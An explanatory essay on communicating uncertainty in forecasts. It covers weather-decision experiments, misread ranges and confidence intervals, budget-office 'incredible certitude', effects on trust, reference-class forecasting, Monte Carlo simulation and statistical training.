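
When a forecaster gives only one number, such as a temperature or a cost, people have to guess how far off it might be. Adding a probability or a range often leads to better decisions, but some readers misunderstand it, and many advisers fear that people will trust them less if they admit doubt.

### Salting the roads

People make better decisions about the weather when forecasts include probabilities, as Joslyn and LeClerc found in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment with the same task, in which 304 students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided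 whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salt is therefore worth buying when the chance of freezing exceeds 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%.

One group saw only a temperature. Two groups saw the temperature and the chance of freezing, given either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F for half of the days and 6.5°F for the other half. The table shows how much more the students' decisions would cost per day, on average, than the best possible decisions.

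| What the forecast included | Extra cost with more accurate forecasts | Extra cost with less accurate forecasts | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Showing students the probability of freezing reduced the extra cost by about a third. When the forecasts became less accurate and the risk of freezing rose, students with probabilities salted more often, while students without them salted less often.

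The advice was always right, so students who followed it every day would have had no extra cost. But the students who received it did not do significantly better than those who saw only a temperature. They knew that the computer had considered the uncertainty and the costs, but not how it reached its advice, which may be why they often ignored it.

Even the students who saw probabilities did not use them very well. Those who mentioned a cut-off said they salted, on average, when the chance of freezing was about 31%, or 27 days in 100. Only two of 155 said they had compared the cost of salt with the penalty. When the chance was just above 17%, students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. Seeing a probability of 20% may have reassured students who should have salted.

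The figures in the table come from 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among 134 who saw the less accurate ones first, probabilities made no clear difference, even after the forecasts improved. Perhaps people pay less attention to probabilities from a forecaster they have learned to distrust. But Roulston, Bolton and colleagues had found a similar benefit in an earlier study that introduced the task, *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found that ranges also helped people outside universities, whatever their education.

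### Taking a range for something definite

A range can only help people who recognize it as a range. In a 2013 experiment, Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn showed people forecasts of the day's highest temperature and the night's lowest, each with a bracket marking the range that had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Although a key explained what each number meant, about 36% of people mistook the top of the bracket for the day's high and the bottom for the night's low. If the best forecast for the day's high was 41°F, with a range from 37°F to 45°F, they would have expected a high of 45°F.

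*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes the deterministic construal error, in which people mistake a display of uncertainty for a statement about one definite outcome. The researchers tried to prevent this error with dashed lines, blurred ends, a key inside the forecast, and a separate line joining the day's high to the night's low, but people kept making it at about the same rate. When the researchers replaced the picture with the same information in words and numbers, 94% of people identified the high and low correctly.

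Weather websites often show the day's high and the night's low together, so people may have seen what they expected to see. Joslyn and Savelli also suggest that one definite outcome is easier to think about than several possible ones, which resembles the explanation for belief digitization. Professionals make the mistake too. In a 2019 study, a third of weather forecasters thought deeper colours on a map meant more rain, when the colours showed a higher chance of rain. Plain text does not always prevent the mistake. Most Germans in a 2020 survey thought a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

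People who understood the brackets already knew that forecasts can be wrong, but they learned how much the temperature was likely to vary. Those who saw only a single temperature expected a wider range of possible temperatures than those who saw the 80% range. For weather, then, a range can show people that a forecast is more precise than they had assumed.

### A precise average and an unpredictable case

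Scientists usually report some uncertainty, but it is often not the kind that a person making a decision needs. Suppose 10,000 people take a training course that raises their yearly earnings by $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $5,000 between people. The uncertainty about the average is

1.96 × 5,000 ÷ √10,000 = 98

so a researcher can be 95% confident that the true average gain is within about $100 of $1,000. This range, called a confidence interval, shrinks as more people take part, but the differences between people do not. If gains follow a bell curve, someone considering the course has only a 58% chance of gaining anything. A reader who applies the narrow range to her own case will think that she is almost certain to gain at least $900, when the chance is about 51%.

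Economists make this mistake with the statistics they use most. Soyer and Hogarth (2012), in *The illusion of predictability*, asked 257 academic economists to interpret a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. In one condition, detailed in the working-paper version, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), an outcome rose by about 1 on average for each unit of an input, with a confidence interval from 0.936 to 1.067. The economists estimated the chance that a person with one unit of the input would have an outcome above 0.936. The right answer was 51%, but 60% of the economists said more than 80%.

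The economists' answers hardly changed when the researchers made individual outcomes much less predictable. Their answers improved somewhat when the researchers added a graph of the individual cases and a statistic for how far those cases lay from the fitted line, but about half still overlooked this variation. Economists who saw only the graph were far more accurate and took less time, although many complained that they did not have enough information. The statistics seem to have distracted the others from the spread that the graph made obvious.

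Only 9% of the economists invited to take part completed the survey, so the exact error rates may not be typical. But other experts make similar mistakes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Those who saw only the uncertainty about the average could greatly overestimate how well a treatment worked. Those who also saw how much individual results varied gave more accurate answers. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports that people offered to pay more for a treatment when they saw the range for the average than when they saw the range for individual results.

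### Why advisers leave uncertainty out

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions and estimates that the evidence cannot support. One of his main examples in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018) is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed laws would affect the American federal budget. In March 2010 the Office and a congressional tax committee predicted, without giving a range, that President Obama's health reforms would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Alan Auerbach had written in 1996 that many estimates of the effects of tax changes were so uncertain that one could honestly report a figure half or twice as large. If that was true of the health reforms, the saving might have been anything from $69 billion to $276 billion.

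In 2017 the Office warned that its estimates for a bill to repeal part of those reforms were uncertain, but it still gave a single figure of $337 billion. Manski suggests that it publish a low figure and a high one, such as the two ends of an 80% range. If Congress needs a single number for its accounts, the Office could publish that too.

Advisers have reasons to prefer giving one number. Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that statistical agencies might lose funding if politicians doubted their figures. A former director of the Budget Office told Manski that Congress would be very unhappy with official predictions that expressed uncertainty. Researchers also get more recognition for strong conclusions than for cautious ones. These are mostly remarks by people in the field, so they show what advisers believe about their audiences, not how audiences would react.

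Manski considers whether incredible certitude might still benefit the public. He finds little evidence that people in general can't cope with uncertainty, which is one defence of it. He accepts that a single number makes decisions simpler, but points out that it may also make them worse. The best defence may be that a shared number helps people coordinate. If every department in a government uses its own inflation forecast, their budgets will be inconsistent. But departments can agree on a number for their accounts without pretending that it is certain.

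### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether advisers are right to worry that showing uncertainty lowers trust. In the study, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, global warming or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

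| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had little or no effect on trust, while the vague sentence clearly reduced trust in the number. In a second experiment, the sentence again reduced trust in the number but not in the source.

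A larger test during the COVID-19 pandemic had similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range from 10% to 34% made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in its source. Saying only that the figure was uncertain could reduce trust in both. A British study that included predictions of future deaths found much the same pattern. But Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists.

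People should rely less on an estimate that could be far out, so a small fall in trust in the number is not necessarily bad. A greater worry is that readers may not grasp how uncertain the number is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people did not rate the number as noticeably more or less certain. They probably had no way to tell whether 142,000 people was a wide range for an unemployment figure, so advisers may need to explain what a range means for the decision.

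Claiming certainty doesn't reliably win trust. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, by Teigen and Juanchich, reports nine studies with 2,784 people. Participants often thought a statement less reliable when the speaker called it certain than when the speaker simply made it. Calling a statement certain suggests that someone might disagree. It can also make a number sound like a minimum, so "it is certain that 200 will be saved" may mean 200 or more. Plain statements seemed more exact and better supported by evidence, which may be why a single number is so persuasive even when it shouldn't be.

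### Forecasts from similar past projects

People's own ranges are usually too narrow, so an adviser can instead base a range on what happened in similar cases. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described a team that Kahneman had joined to write a school course on judgment and decision-making. The team's members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on such courses, how long other teams had taken. He answered that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert already knew this when he forecast that the team would finish within 30 months, but it took eight years.

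Kahneman and Lovallo distinguished the inside view, a forecast based on the details of a plan, from the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Suppose a town expects a new library to cost $10 million. Its planners find ten similar libraries and divide each one's final cost by its budget at the same stage of planning. From lowest to highest, the ratios are 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.30, 1.40, 1.60 and 2.25.

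The average is 1.30, so the town should expect to pay about $13 million. A budget of $14 million would have been enough for eight of the ten. The planners can choose a budget the way a shop owner chooses how much to stock. If each dollar of overspending is four times as bad as a dollar set aside needlessly, they should choose the budget that is enough 80% of the time.

The architect may object that this library is unusually simple and will cost only $10.5 million. In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed adjusting the class average toward such an estimate only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies, as in the formula for moderate predictions. If the class average is $13 million and architects' estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with final costs, the forecast is 13 + 0.4 × (10.5 − 13), or $12 million.

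Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, helped to prepare British government guidance of this kind in 2004, based on past transport projects. To have an 80% chance of staying within budget, planners had to add 32% to cost estimates for roads and 57% to those for railways. An early application to a tram line in Edinburgh raised the estimate from £255 million to £400 million, but the line cost more than £770 million and was shorter than planned. One project in five should exceed such a budget, so one overrun does not discredit the method, but an overrun this large suggests that the past projects did not include enough cases like the tram.

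Choosing the reference class is the hardest part. Planners could compare the library with all public buildings, all libraries, or only libraries by the same builder, and get a different forecast from each. A narrow class may contain only two or three cases, while a broad one may include many that are not very similar to the library. Planners who want a low forecast can also choose a class that produces one. For something truly new, there may be no good class.

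### Simulating many possible results

When there are no records of similar projects but people know something about the parts of a plan, they can use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose a baker can rent a festival stall for $1,500. She thinks she will have 200, 300 or 400 customers, all equally likely, and earn $4, $6 or $8 from each after paying for ingredients, also equally likely. With the average values, her profit would be 300 × $6 − $1,500 = $300. A computer can simulate the day many times, drawing both values at random each time. One trial might draw 400 customers and $4, for a profit of $100, and the next 200 customers and $6, for a loss of $300. She can then count how often each result occurred.

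This example has only nine combinations, so we can work out what the simulation should show. If the two inputs are independent, her average profit is $300, but she loses money in three of the nine cases, and in one of them she loses $700. If she can't afford to lose $700, knowing about that possible loss is more useful to her than knowing the average.

With 10,000 trials, the simulated chance of a loss will usually be within one percentage point of the 33% that her assumptions imply. More trials would bring it closer, but they would not make her assumptions more accurate. The table shows how much the answer depends on those assumptions.

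| What the baker assumes | Average profit | Chance of a loss | Chance of losing $700 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 400 customers, independent of earnings per customer | $300 | 33% | 11% |
| 100, 300 or 500 customers instead | $300 | 44% | 33% |
| More customers always means higher earnings per customer | $433 | 33% | 33% |
| More customers always means lower earnings per customer | $167 | 0% | 0% |

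Treating the inputs as independent hides most of the risk of a large loss if good weather brings more people and makes them spend more, but it exaggerates that risk if crowds lead each person to buy less because of the queues. Simulation software will produce a precise-looking percentage either way, so a careful planner tries several plausible assumptions and checks whether her decision changes. She should also compare the simulated range with what happened at similar events, because people who guess too narrow a range for every input will probably get too narrow a range for the result.

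### Statistical training and everyday problems

Better forecasts are of limited use to people who don't think statistically. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett tested whether statistical thinking can be taught. They trained people in the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples give more reliable estimates. Some learned the formal rule, some studied worked examples and some did both. Both kinds of training made people more likely to reason statistically when they later answered questions about everyday matters, and the combination worked best.

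People might reason statistically only because a lesson has just reminded them to. So Fong and colleagues also telephoned students on an introductory statistics course, supposedly for a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's best new player usually does less well in his second year, which is another case of regression toward the mean. Students were more likely to give a statistical explanation at the end of the course than at the beginning, though the caller never mentioned statistics.

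The benefit of statistical training can narrow with time. In 1991 Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing. Right afterwards, they did equally well on problems from both fields. Two weeks later they did better in the field they had studied, but they still did better than untrained people in the other. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett reported in 1988 that graduate training in psychology and medicine improved statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while training in law and chemistry did not.

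Training can also improve real forecasts. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported on four years of tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for political events around the world. Some had received less than an hour of training, which included advice to look at similar past cases. Their accuracy scores, based on the squared gap between their probabilities and what happened, were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. These forecasters knew their probabilities would be scored. The economists who misread the regression had much more statistical training, but the tables they usually read drew their attention to the average.
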